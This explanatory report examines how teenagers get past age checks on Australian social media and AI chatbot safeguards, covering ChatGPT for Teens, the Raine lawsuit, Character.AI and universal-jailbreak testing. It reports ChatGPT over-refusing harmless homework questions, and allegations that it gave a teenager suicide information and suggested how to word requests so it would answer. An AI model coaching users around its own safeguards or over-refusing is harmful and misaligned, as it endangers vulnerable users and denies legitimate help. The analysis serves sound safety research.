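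Complaints from adults show that age prediction sometimes mistakes them for teenagers, but not how often. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adult subscribers who found themselves in teen mode, and suggests that new accounts and late-night use may be among the causes. Some users objected more to having to prove their age than to the mistake itself. One wrote on Reddit that they would cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) says that YouTube's system has wrongly caught "countless" adults, but nobody outside the company seems to have counted them. A few hundred angry posts could come from a system that wrongly flags one adult in a thousand or one in ten.

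Companies may find it hard to measure these errors. To know how many minors a model misses, OpenAI needs a sample of users whose real ages it knows. People who have verified their age are a poor sample, because they are mostly adults who wanted a restriction lifted. The company also hears about only one kind of error, because adults in teen mode complain and 14-year-olds with adult access don't. A company that adjusted its threshold in response to complaints would keep raising it and miss more minors each time.

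## Australia's under-16 account ban as a test

Researchers who survey children usually know the children's ages, unlike the companies. In Australia, two research teams questioned children shortly before the national age limit of 16 took effect and again about three months later. By then, most of the under-16s were still using the restricted platforms. People disagree about whether teenagers had beaten the age checks or the platforms had hardly used them.

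### What the law requires

The ban came into force on 10 December 2025. In its first evaluation of the law, *Early days, early insights* (2026), the regulator eSafety lists ten platforms that it considers covered: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. The law requires "reasonable steps" but lets each platform choose its age check. eSafety told the platforms to prepare to find and remove children's existing accounts and to stop children from opening new ones. It also told them, months before the start date, that a user's own word about their age would not be enough.

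The maximum fine is 150,000 penalty units, which Australian law uses to set fines. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) gives this as A$49.5 million, or A$330 per unit. eSafety's website gives A$54.6 million, or A$364 per unit, probably because the value of a unit has gone up.

The law restricts accounts but not viewing, so a 13-year-old may still watch YouTube without logging in. Many children did so before the ban. In eSafety's first survey, 78% of 10- to 15-year-olds had used YouTube in the previous four weeks, but only 33% had used it and had their own account. Figures for how many under-16s "still use" the platforms therefore don't measure circumvention, because they include a lot of use that the law allows.

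### Fewer accounts, much the same use

eSafety designed its evaluation with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. In November and December 2025 it surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, each with a parent. In March and April 2026 it went back to 1,021 of these pairs, and the published results cover the 803 children who were still under 16.

The share of children with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used such a platform in the previous four weeks fell much less, from 85.9% to 81.5%. About three in five children used social media at least once a day in both surveys.

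Of every 100 children, about 52 had an account before the ban. Three months later, 37 of them still had one, 13 did not, and the rest were unsure or didn't say. Ten of the 13 still used the platforms without an account of their own, so only three had stopped. Another five children had an account in the second survey but not in the first.

These figures have no comparison group. The children were about four months older the second time, and older children use social media more, so account ownership might have risen slightly without the law. In that case the ban reduced it by a little more than ten percentage points. On the other hand, some children may not have wanted to tell the regulator about an account they weren't supposed to have.

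According to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026), the government said in June that more than 5 million accounts held by under-16s had been closed. The University of Sydney's *Australia banned under-16s from social media* reports that Australia has only 1.2 million people aged 13 to 16. That is about four closed accounts per person, so many must have been spare or abandoned, or have belonged to younger children. Closing one account makes little difference to a young person who still has another, and the communications minister, Anika Wells, said that many young people had several.

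According to the University of Sydney article, eSafety reported a 37% fall in the number of under-16s with accounts. The children's own answers show a fall of about 20%. The larger figure may come from an earlier eSafety survey of parents. If so, accounts that parents didn't know about could explain part of the difference.

Some activity seems to have moved elsewhere. The share of children who used messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and the share who used Pinterest, which the ban doesn't cover, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Reddit use also rose, from 6.1% to 9.4%, even though the ban covers it. eSafety warns that some of these changes could be ordinary fluctuation. Children used AI chatbots about as often as before. In Barnes and colleagues' survey, more adolescents said they had cut down on AI companions since the ban than said they were using them more.

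### What parents stopped noticing

Parents became less aware of their children's social media use. Among children who had used social media in the previous four weeks, the share whose parent didn't know rose from 23.3% to 33.3%, and the share whose parent was certain they had used it fell from 67.6% to 52.2%.

The change appeared only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds. Parents as a whole were no less aware of their children's use of messaging services, online games or AI chatbots, so they hadn't just stopped paying attention. Some probably assumed that the law had closed the accounts, and some children may have stopped mentioning theirs. Parents may also have known about the accounts but not wanted to say so in a government survey, although neither they nor their children could be punished.

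If parents do know less, the ban has a downside for the children who still have accounts. A mother who thinks her daughter's account is gone won't ask who has been messaging her there, and the daughter has a new reason not to bring it up.

Children's beliefs about their peers also changed, and by more than their behaviour did. The share who said it was quite or very true that "most kids my age use social media" fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought children without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Among parents, the share who felt pressure to go along with what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%.

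This may be the most encouraging result for supporters of the ban, because much of the appeal of a social network is that everyone else is on it. If children believe their friends have left, they have less reason to get round the ban. But most of their friends haven't left, and children may stop believing this once they notice.

### Either side of a sixteenth birthday

In a study published in the medical journal BMJ in June 2026, Barnes and colleagues recruited 436 adolescents aged 12 to 16 and surveyed 408 of them again after three months. In the second survey, 86% of the 12- and 13-year-olds and 89% of the 14- and 15-year-olds had used a restricted platform in the previous week. Daily use of social media in general barely changed among the youngest group (from 51% to 49%), fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over.

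To estimate how much of this was due to the law, the researchers used a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. A girl one month short of 16 and a girl one month past it should be alike in most ways, except that the law bars only the younger one from having an account. The researchers fitted one line relating daily use to age among under-16s and another among those aged 16 and over, giving more weight to people closer to the cut-off. The gap between the two lines at exactly 16 is the estimated effect of the ban. If the ban greatly reduced daily use, the line for under-16s should end well below the point where the other line starts.

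They found no convincing jump in daily use. The estimated gap was about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of effects compatible with the data) from −92 to 83 points. The ban could therefore have almost eliminated daily use, had no effect or made daily use far more common.

Even as planned, the study could reliably detect only a very large effect. Barnes and colleagues designed it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 45-percentage-point gap, with daily use at 90% on one side of the cut-off and 45% on the other. It would probably have missed a 10-point drop in daily use caused by the ban.

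The test was much weaker than planned, because only 49 adolescents below the cut-off and 38 above it were close enough to it in age to be included. An interval 175 points wide implies a standard error of about 45 points (175/3.92). At the study's 2.5% significance level, an estimate has to be about 2.24 standard errors from zero to be significant, so the estimated gap would have to reach about 100 points, the largest gap possible. The researchers describe the study as underpowered, and its result shouldn't be read as evidence that the ban had no effect.

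A ban that worked quite well on 13-year-olds could still produce hardly any jump at the sixteenth birthday. Someone who had turned 16 a week before the second survey had spent nearly the whole three months under the ban, and might not yet have replaced a lost account. Age checks are also least effective just below the limit. With the 3-year error used earlier to illustrate face scans, a child three months short of 16 would pass a check set at 16 about 47% of the time.

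A simpler comparison suggests a modest effect. The share who used a restricted platform every day fell by 12 points among 14- and 15-year-olds (from 77% to 65%) and by 4 points among those aged 16 and over (from 89% to 85%). The ban could have caused the 8-point difference, but so could chance, because the younger group had fewer than 200 members and the older group about 100. The sample was also not typical of the country, since two-thirds of the participants lived in New South Wales and the researchers had recruited some families through advertisements on social media.

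### Fifty accounts that nobody checked

By July 2026, KJR, the Melbourne software testing firm that ran the government's trial of age-check technology before the ban, had tested the platforms by opening 50 accounts on nine of the ten. ICTbusiness' *Australian Social Media Age Checks Still Ineffective* reports that no platform accepted a user who gave an age under 16, but that none required proof of age for the 50 accounts, which were registered as belonging to 16-year-olds. Only Kick, an Australian live-streaming service, refused to open an account without proof, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check*.

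Under-16s could therefore open accounts by giving a false age. A child's new account gives age-inference software as little to judge as a new test account does, so platforms that rely on such software can't easily dismiss the test on those grounds. KJR has a stake in the question, since its trial looks better if the platforms are at fault rather than the technology, but anyone with a spare email address could repeat the test.

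eSafety had found similar problems in March. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), its first compliance update, reported that some platforms had encouraged users to try an age check even though they had already given an age under 16. Some also let children repeat the same check until it put them at 16 or over. In the earlier face-scan example, five independent tries at a mark of 16 would let about 90% of 15-year-olds through.

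The update also criticised platforms for making it hard for parents to report underage accounts and doing too little to stop new ones. Mediaweek's *eSafety puts five social platforms on notice* adds that some appeared to rely too heavily on the age users gave at sign-up. eSafety's concerns were about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. However, its *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* also acknowledged that platforms had removed accounts on a large scale and made ways to report a child's account more visible.

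The platforms say they are complying. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August Meta had removed more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts it judged to belong to under-16s. Its software scans posts, profiles and captions for clues such as birthday parties and school grades. Meta also complained that platforms were removing teenagers inconsistently, and asked for "a single reliable age signal" from the app store or the phone's operating system.

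Meta's proposal has some merit, because a single check would prevent a child from trying one platform after another until one let her in, and it would take the decision away from companies that gain users when a check fails. But it would also shift much of the work from Meta to Apple and Google, and an older brother who passed the check once could unlock every app on his sister's phone.

### Beaten or barely switched on

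Two explanations fit the BMJ study's findings, and its press coverage used both. BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, announced that many under-16s were actively bypassing the restrictions. The University of Newcastle's *Australia's social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026) focused more on the fact that young people hadn't consistently faced an age check.

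If BMJ Group's emphasis is right, the design is mainly at fault, because a check will fail when the people it applies to want to get past it. Many people had predicted this. Before the ban, The Standard's *Australia's teen social media ban faces a new wildcard* quoted a Perth schoolgirl who had tried five face-estimation products. She said of her peers, "They can get their brother or sister to take a photo." The other possibility is that nobody yet knows how well the checks would work, because the platforms seldom used them.

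eSafety's survey has the most direct evidence. It asked the 357 children who still had accounts how they had kept them, and they could give several reasons.

| Reason for still having an account | Share of children |
|---|---|
| The platform had not yet asked for proof of age | 50.2% |
| The account listed an age of 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The platform's check got the child's age wrong | 18.2% |
| The child used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
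| A parent helped the child get round the restriction | 10.9% |
| The child opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| The child used a VPN | 7.4% |
| A parent reported the account, but the platform left it open | 4.1% |
| The child appealed and got the account back | 2.5% |

eSafety concludes that inaction by the platforms was the main reason. It was certainly the most common answer, but partly because the survey had one option for it and spread circumvention over several. Tricks, parents' help, new accounts and VPNs add up to 39%, if no child gave two of these reasons. With false ages included, the total could be as high as 76%. The combined figures also appear to count a child who gave a reason for any one of her accounts. On individual platforms, the share who hadn't been asked for proof ranged from 28% on Facebook to 49% on YouTube.

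Much therefore depends on how one counts false ages. A girl who claims to be 16 has circumvented the rule, but the platform that accepted her claim was relying on self-declared age, which eSafety had told it not to do. She may also have lied years earlier. If she claimed to be 13 when she was 10 to get past the previous age limit, her account would show her as 16 when she was 13, and she could keep it through the ban without doing anything.

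In the BMJ study, among under-16s who still used the restricted platforms, 54% of the younger group and 68% of the older group used their own accounts. Between 15% and 19% used a "fake account", in the survey's wording, and 2% to 3% used a VPN or something similar. Only 13% of the younger group and 27% of the older group said a platform had asked them for a selfie or picture. Together with KJR's test, these results make it fairly clear that in the first few months most children who kept their accounts didn't have to defeat a strong check.

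Strong checks might still not have stopped them. Children had little need for make-up or a VPN while a false birthday worked, so the small number who used such tricks is weak evidence of how many could. Participants in the Melbourne focus groups had also found easier ways in.

A survey by Pureprofile, a commercial research company, gives a rough idea of what wider use of face scans might achieve. According to AdNews' *Most under 16’s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026), only 31% of children had ever had to do a face scan, and close to half of those said they had passed as over 16. Scans had therefore turned away about one child in six. If every child had faced one and the pass rate had stayed the same, scans would have turned away about half, roughly three times as many, and the other half would have kept their accounts. The pass rate could rise as more children looked for tricks,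 or fall if platforms limited retries and set a higher pass mark.

Only six children in eSafety's survey had a Kick account, too few to compare Kick, which demanded proof of age, with the platforms that didn't. Barnes and colleagues point instead to a fall in visits to British pornography sites, which they put at 30% to 50%. The fall is evidence that checks can change behaviour when sites use them, although the figures include adults.

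The evidence mostly supports the view that the platforms barely used their checks, though the face-scan results suggest that many teenagers would have got through anyway. The two failures are connected because the Australian law relies on companies to choose and run the checks, and those companies lose users when a check works. Rob Nicholls, a researcher at the University of Sydney quoted in Biometric Update's *Social media giants not properly following Australia age check rules, says eSafety*, called the gaps "not accidental" and attributed them to rational commercial behaviour. If he is right, weak enforcement was a foreseeable result of the law's design, and better face scans alone won't fix it.

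### Enforcement and later results

A year after the ban began, no court appears to have fined a platform under it. In June 2026 the government announced plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million. The bill would also let the eSafety commissioner demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). Such documents could help show whether a company knew its checks were weak. A Senate committee backed the bill in August (Jacqueline So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*).

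It is unclear whether the higher fine is in force. Byron Kaye of Reuters wrote in July that Australia had doubled it, but ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) still gave the old figure in November. The commissioner seems to have received the new powers, though. Wells said in October that the commissioner was using them to prepare a Federal Court case over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. eSafety had not filed the case by 20 October, and no later filing appears to be public.

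The law is also being challenged in the High Court, which in early November heard two cases against it, one from Reddit and one from the Digital Freedom Project, a rights group in Sydney. The group argues that the ban takes away young Australians' implied constitutional right to political communication. Reddit objects on grounds of privacy and political expression, and says it doesn't belong in the same category as the other platforms. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

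The Digital Duty of Care Act, which Parliament passed later that month, carries much larger penalties, up to 5% of a company's global revenue according to McGuirk. For a company with revenue of A$100 billion, that would be A$5 billion, about 100 times the original maximum under the account ban. But the Act creates a separate duty to prevent foreseeable harm, so it doesn't raise the fine for letting under-16s keep accounts.

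There is little newer evidence on children's behaviour. Pureprofile found in June that 78% of under-16s still had access to social media, and data published in August showed that teenagers' use of TikTok had fallen by one percentage point, according to Stanciuc. eSafety planned another round of its survey for June and July, but doesn't appear to have published the results. Both research teams also planned follow-ups for the end of 2026, a year after the ban began. Unless the platforms have started asking many more children for proof of age, it will also be hard to tell from those surveys how well the checks work against teenagers who try to get past them.

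## Chatbot refusals and filters when the user is a teenager

Getting past the age check defeats the main safeguard on a social network, but a teenager using an AI chatbot still has to get the answer she wants. The developer can restrict her account, train the model to refuse some requests, use separate software to check her messages and the chatbot's replies, look for warning signs across a whole conversation, and alert a parent or staff member. These safeguards use different information, so they fail in different ways.

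ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17, has some form of most of these safeguards. OpenAI began rolling it out on 18 August 2026, about a year after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued the company over his conversations with an earlier version of ChatGPT.

### From the account setting to the alert

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users automatically get the teen version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the company's age prediction puts them under 18. This setting determines how strict the other protections are, so a 15-year-old who uses an adult account, whether her own or her mother's, gets the adult version of all of them.

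Some restrictions may give teenagers a reason to leave the teen version of a chatbot. If a user seems to be taking a shortcut on her homework, ChatGPT for Teens can steer her to Study Mode, which offers questions and hints instead of a finished answer. Far more teenagers have an essay due than want forbidden material. A teenager who gets her brother to verify her account as an adult's so that she can finish an essay also loses the protections on eating disorders and self-harm, which she may never have minded.

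The next layer is the model's own refusals. During training, developers reward the model for declining some requests and for answering others carefully. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in a public document called the Model Spec, which has separate principles for users under 18. For these users, the model is supposed to take extra care with self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit material. It also shouldn't use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

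A trained model can handle wording that nobody anticipated, and it can answer part of a question, for example by explaining why a crash diet is dangerous without providing a plan for one. But it can rely only on what the user says about who she is and why she is asking. The same question about diet pills could come from a girl writing a biology essay or from one who has stopped eating.

*Classifiers*, the programs behind content filters, score how likely a text or image is to belong to a forbidden category. An input classifier scores the user's message, and an output classifier scores the reply, which helps when an innocent-looking question leads to a harmful answer. Wording that gets past the model's refusals may not get past a separate classifier. However, a classifier that scores each message separately can miss meaning that depends on the rest of the conversation.

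In the *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines' lawyers at Edelson PC allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They also allege that the last image he uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, although months of earlier messages made its meaning clear.

A check across the whole conversation can combine weak signals. Suppose one teenage user in 1,000 is in crisis, and a certain kind of message is three times as likely to come from a teenager in crisis as from any other. One such message raises the probability of a crisis to only about 0.3%. If the messages were independent, six would raise it to 42% and eight to 87%. Real messages aren't independent, since a girl writing a sad novel will send many such messages, but the pattern over time is also informative. Edelson PC alleges that Adam's flagged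 messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

This kind of check loses its advantage if the user starts again on another account. It may also conflict with the privacy setting that lets parents turn off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Turning memory off may make a teenager less attached to the chatbot, but it may also leave the model with less context when she says something worrying.

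Alerts rely partly on trust because they involve another person. Parents who have linked their account to their teenager's can't read the chats, but they can be notified in what OpenAI calls "limited high-risk situations", and the August launch added alerts about eating disorders. In Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* (2026), Mark Beare, who runs the security company's consumer business, points out that alerts work only on linked accounts. Teenagers whose accounts aren't linked still get the default protections, but their parents won't be alerted to a crisis.

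False alarms limit how far a company can go in acting on alerts. According to OpenAI documentation cited by Edelson PC, the company's moderation software detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. If 10,000 of 10 million teenagers were in crisis, a system that was right about 99.8% of them and 99.8% of the rest would raise about 9,980 correct alerts and 19,980 false ones. A parent can deal with a false alarm through an awkward talk, but a company that sent the police each time would needlessly frighten about two families for every one it helped.

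### What happens over a long conversation

A model's refusals and an output classifier should be much stronger together than either is alone, unless both tend to fail on the same requests. If the model wrongly answers 5% of risky requests and the classifier misses 10% of harmful replies, only 0.5% of risky requests get a harmful reply, provided the classifier catches these replies as reliably as other harmful text. If the same ambiguity causes both to fail, the figure could be as high as 5%.

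If each request independently had a 0.5% chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one in *n* requests would be 1 − 0.995ⁿ, or 39% after 100 requests and 92% after 500. A teenager could get a harmful reply by continuing to ask, without any special technique. Edelson PC alleges that by March 2025 Adam was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day.

The risk can also increase as the conversation goes on. In an August 2025 blog post quoted by Edelson PC, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The lawyers also compare two scores for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It handled 100% of requests for self-harm instructions correctly when testers asked one question at a time, but only 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The 100% score was a poor guide to how the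 model would behave with someone who talked to it every night, though length might not explain the whole difference, because the longer test may also have used harder requests.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) describes new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. These could catch the weakness that single-question tests miss, though the update included no results.

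### What tests of the protections found

The most detailed outside test of ChatGPT's parental controls predates ChatGPT for Teens. Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, covered seven subjects: physical harm, pornography, privacy violations, health, fraud, hate speech and malware. They used another company's AI model to write requests in the voices of children and teenagers, then had software revise each request up to 15 times, stopping early if it drew an inappropriate answer. Adults entered a selection of these requests on the ordinary ChatGPT website, using a child's account, and monitored the linked parent's inbox. A version of ChatGPT graded the answers, and people reviewed every answer it marked as bad and a tenth of those it passed.

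No session about privacy, fraud, hate speech or malware produced an alert to the parent. Sessions about physical harm triggered alerts most often, and those about pornography and health did so occasionally. The current model gave few inappropriate answers, mainly on health and sexual content, while two older models gave more. This improvement is probably real, because the researchers had refined their requests against the current model, which should have made it do worse than the older ones.

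They also found that ChatGPT often refused harmless requests, especially those containing a sensitive keyword. It blocked questions about anatomy homework, historical sources that quoted slurs, and how to avoid being hacked. Parents were not told about these refusals either. A teenager who can't get help with biology homework has a good reason to look for a way round the filter, and may keep using that workaround for other things.

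Ersoz and colleagues write in their introduction that they will compare ChatGPT with parental controls off and on, but their published results cover only sessions with the controls on and include few exact rates. The study therefore can't show how much the controls add to the model's ordinary refusals. A missing alert also isn't necessarily a failure, since OpenAI may have decided that parents shouldn't be told about every question on malware.

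The Family Online Safety Institute, an American non-profit, tested the earlier parental controls with a simulated teen account in November 2025. According to Malwarebytes, it called the protections "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent in blocking harmful content". TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) lists problems with age assurance, slow enforcement, risky content and purchases within the chat. Automatic placement in the teen version has since made the protections less optional, because the basic ones no longer depend on a parent switching them on. OpenAI still warns that changes to parental controls may not take effect at once and that some apply only to new conversations.

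Other tests have produced more alarming numbers. In August 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and classed more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 responses as dangerous (Fortune, 2025). In a later test, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning violent attacks, and ChatGPT offered help 61% of the time, according to Malwarebytes. Because the researchers deliberately chose dangerous requests, these figures don't show how often teenagers get harmful responses in ordinary use. Both tests came before the August 2026 launch.

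Benchmarks compare models by putting the same questions to each. MinorBench, released in 2025, tested six models on 299 questions that a chatbot should refuse to answer for a child. Refusals varied widely, both between models and with the instructions each model had received. OpenAI has begun to include tests for under-18s in the safety reports it publishes with new models. These tests cover self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. Such testing helps a developer notice when a new model is worse than the last, but a chatbot that refused everything would get full marks on a test that counted only refusals. Questions put directly to a model also cannot show whether real 15-year-olds end up in the teen version.

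### What a scripted teenager can't show

An adult posing as a 13-year-old boy can show that a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a certain request. To estimate how often real boys get such an answer, researchers would also need to know how many of them ask, how they word the request, and what they do after a refusal. A real boy may give up at the first refusal or return to the same subject every night for a month, while a tester with a list of 60 questions goes on to the next one.

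The wording of a script is also a problem. Ersoz and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check their AI-written requests with child development specialists or against records of how children talk to chatbots. Children make spelling mistakes, go off topic, switch between languages and appeal to sympathy. A filter could handle such messages worse than tidy ones. It could also handle them better, because a child who isn't trying to hide anything may say exactly what she means.

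Test accounts also have no history of use. A researcher who opens a new account and declares an age of 13 bypasses age prediction. If she claims to be an adult, the system judges her age from an adult's working hours and typing habits, which tells her little about how it would classify a teenager. A new account also lacks months of saved memories, which the Raine case suggests may matter.

Scripted tests are least useful for measuring harm. A tester who receives dangerous advice only records it, and researchers cannot ethically give the same advice to a suicidal 15-year-old to see its effect. Nor can a script show whether a teenager would respond to a refusal by turning to her mother, another chatbot or no one. Researchers could learn more from conversations that teenagers agree to share, or from figures that companies publish about real use, such as how often conversations that set off a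 warning end in a harmful reply. Companies hold most of the relevant conversations, and some are now evidence in court.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son's death. They allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed information about suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies causing his death. In its answer to the lawsuit that November, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

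OpenAI also argued that the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's own "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to TechSpot. Its terms of service forbid users to ask for advice on self-harm or to bypass safety measures, and the company said Adam had bypassed them, according to Storyboard18.

The Raines answer this mainly by pointing to OpenAI's choices. In the complaint, Edelson PC alleges that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed". Until May 2024, OpenAI instructed the model to refuse to discuss self-harm. The company then told it to give users space to feel heard and not to end the conversation, while still not encouraging self-harm. In February 2025, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. The lawyers contrast this with ChatGPT's flat refusal to reproduce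 copyrighted books. They say that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with Adam, despite the 377 flagged messages.

They also allege that ChatGPT suggested how to present a request so that it would answer. If that is true, it badly weakens the claim that he defeated the safeguards, because the product told him how to get around them.

The 100 referrals and the 377 flags could both be accurate. If so, OpenAI's software often detected the danger, and the question is whether pointing him to outside help was enough. Ending the conversation might not have been safe either, since it could have left him alone. Ateev Mehrotra, a doctor and researcher, told Fortune that chatbots mostly respond to suicidal thoughts by putting the problem "right back on the person", whereas a clinician can step in. In 2025, the closest a chatbot could have come to stepping in was alerting someone who knew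 him. OpenAI introduced parental notifications that September, five months after he died.

Whether circumvention excuses the company depends largely on whether the company could have foreseen it. American product liability law generally requires manufacturers to allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse. A company that sells medicine in a child-resistant bottle can't easily defend a faulty cap by saying that the child shouldn't have opened it, because the cap is there to stop the child. The teen protections on a chatbot have much the same purpose. People had been openly collecting jailbreaks since 2023, so OpenAI must have known that some users would try to get round its refusals. When it announced parental controls after Adam's death, it said that guardrails "can be bypassed if someone is intentionally trying to get around them", but this is only indirect evidence of what it knew before he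 died.

OpenAI can reply that a 16-year-old is not a toddler, and that a developer can foresee evasion in general without knowing how to prevent it, short of refusing to talk to every unhappy teenager. That is a reasonable point about how much to expect of a safeguard, but the attempt is still foreseeable. A term of service that forbids suicidal teenagers from mentioning suicide protects the company much more than the teenagers.

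OpenAI seems to have a stronger argument on causation. Even if its safeguards were badly designed, the Raines have to connect the defects to their son's death, and the company says that the full chat history gives a different picture from the excerpts in the complaint. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and in a December update to its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it said that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

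No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence yet. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). An order by the Superior Court of California (2026) lists the Raines' case among them. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In a separate case about a man who killed his mother and himself, a federal judge refused in April to wait for the state courts, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

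Courts may first have to decide whether a chatbot is a product, because product liability doesn't normally cover services. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In May 2025, a federal court in Florida treated another company's chatbot, Character.AI, as a product, at least for claims about specific design features. The case concerned a teenager who died by suicide after using the companion service. The judge dismissed one claim but let most of them go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The judge was deciding only whether the family had a case to argue, and made no finding that the chatbot had caused the death.

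### Taking the conversation away

Five months after that ruling, Character.AI announced that it would stop offering open-ended chat to users under 18 by 25 November 2025. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit as the date approached. Under-18s could still use the characters in other ways, such as making stories and videos. The company also said it would introduce age assurance to identify minors.

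A conversation on a companion service can do harm even if a classifier would not block any message in it. For example, a 14-year-old may spend four hours a night in affectionate conversation with a character and stop seeing her friends. Removing chat would prevent this, but filtering individual replies would not, however strict the filter.

Character.AI's restrictions on minors, however, depend entirely on the account's age setting. A teenager who passes for an adult regains everything the company took away, whereas getting past a filter once yields only one bad answer. She also has more reason to try, because she has lost a companion and not just an answer. TechRepublic cites a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, in which 33% of teenagers who used AI companions had at least once chosen one over a real person for an important conversation.

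The Wall Street Journal reported that teenagers were saying tearful goodbyes to their chatbots as the deadline approached. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* provides more systematic evidence, although it concerns companion chatbots in general and not only this change. It draws on 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that software had classed as relevant to teenagers. Some users described grief or distress when a service changed or went down, even though they knew the companion was artificial. Others worried about their dependence, and about schoolwork and friendships that had suffered.

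These posts can't show how common such feelings are. The researchers searched for signs of attachment, distress and overuse, so users who were content or who quit without being bothered would rarely appear. They also couldn't verify anyone's age. In a check on 1,000 posts, the classifier was correct for 95% of the posts it labelled as teen-relevant, but it missed about a quarter of the teen-relevant posts.

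The distress is a reason to plan the withdrawal carefully, but not necessarily to keep the chat. The chatbot may have become a problem for a teenager who is devastated to lose it, but she may also have had nobody else to talk to. Earlier research that the study cites recommends advance notice, support during the change, and a way for users to keep their conversations. Character.AI gave about four weeks' notice. There seems to be no reliable public count of how many under-18s then gave up companion chatbots, lied about their age or moved to another service, so it is too early to say whether the restriction succeeded or pushed teenagers to other services.

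### When one success could be a disaster

AI developers build their toughest safeguards against *catastrophic misuse*, such as using a chatbot to help make a biological weapon. They judge these safeguards largely by how much effort experts need to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in an area.

In early 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, reported that outside testers had spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype with input and output classifiers. None of them found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic then built a version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than an unguarded model, and opened it to a public challenge. Within a week, four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them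 with a universal jailbreak. A safeguard that is nearly unbreakable may therefore not be one that people can comfortably use.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had examined. But they had become harder to find: its experts took about 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

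A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to defeat is a useful barrier against a would-be terrorist, who may lack the skill or attract attention while trying, but that time doesn't show how well the safeguard protects teenagers. The average teenager is not an expert and may never attack the safeguard. But there are millions of teenagers, and most of the harm may come from ordinary questions that the chatbot answers badly. As an invented example, suppose teenagers make 10 million risky requests a month in ordinary words.

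| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Risky requests that get a harmful answer | 2% | 0.2% |
| Harmful answers a month | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Expert time to find a universal jailbreak | 40 hours | 10 minutes |

Filter A is clearly better against a weapon-maker. For teenagers, Filter B prevents 180,000 harmful answers a month, even though an expert could break it quickly. That advantage lasts only while few teenagers use the expert's method. If someone shared a jailbreak for Filter B that always worked, and more than about 1.8% of requests used it, Filter B would let through more harmful answers than Filter A. A filter's average performance matters most for teenagers, but developers can't ignore the worst case because teenagers share methods.

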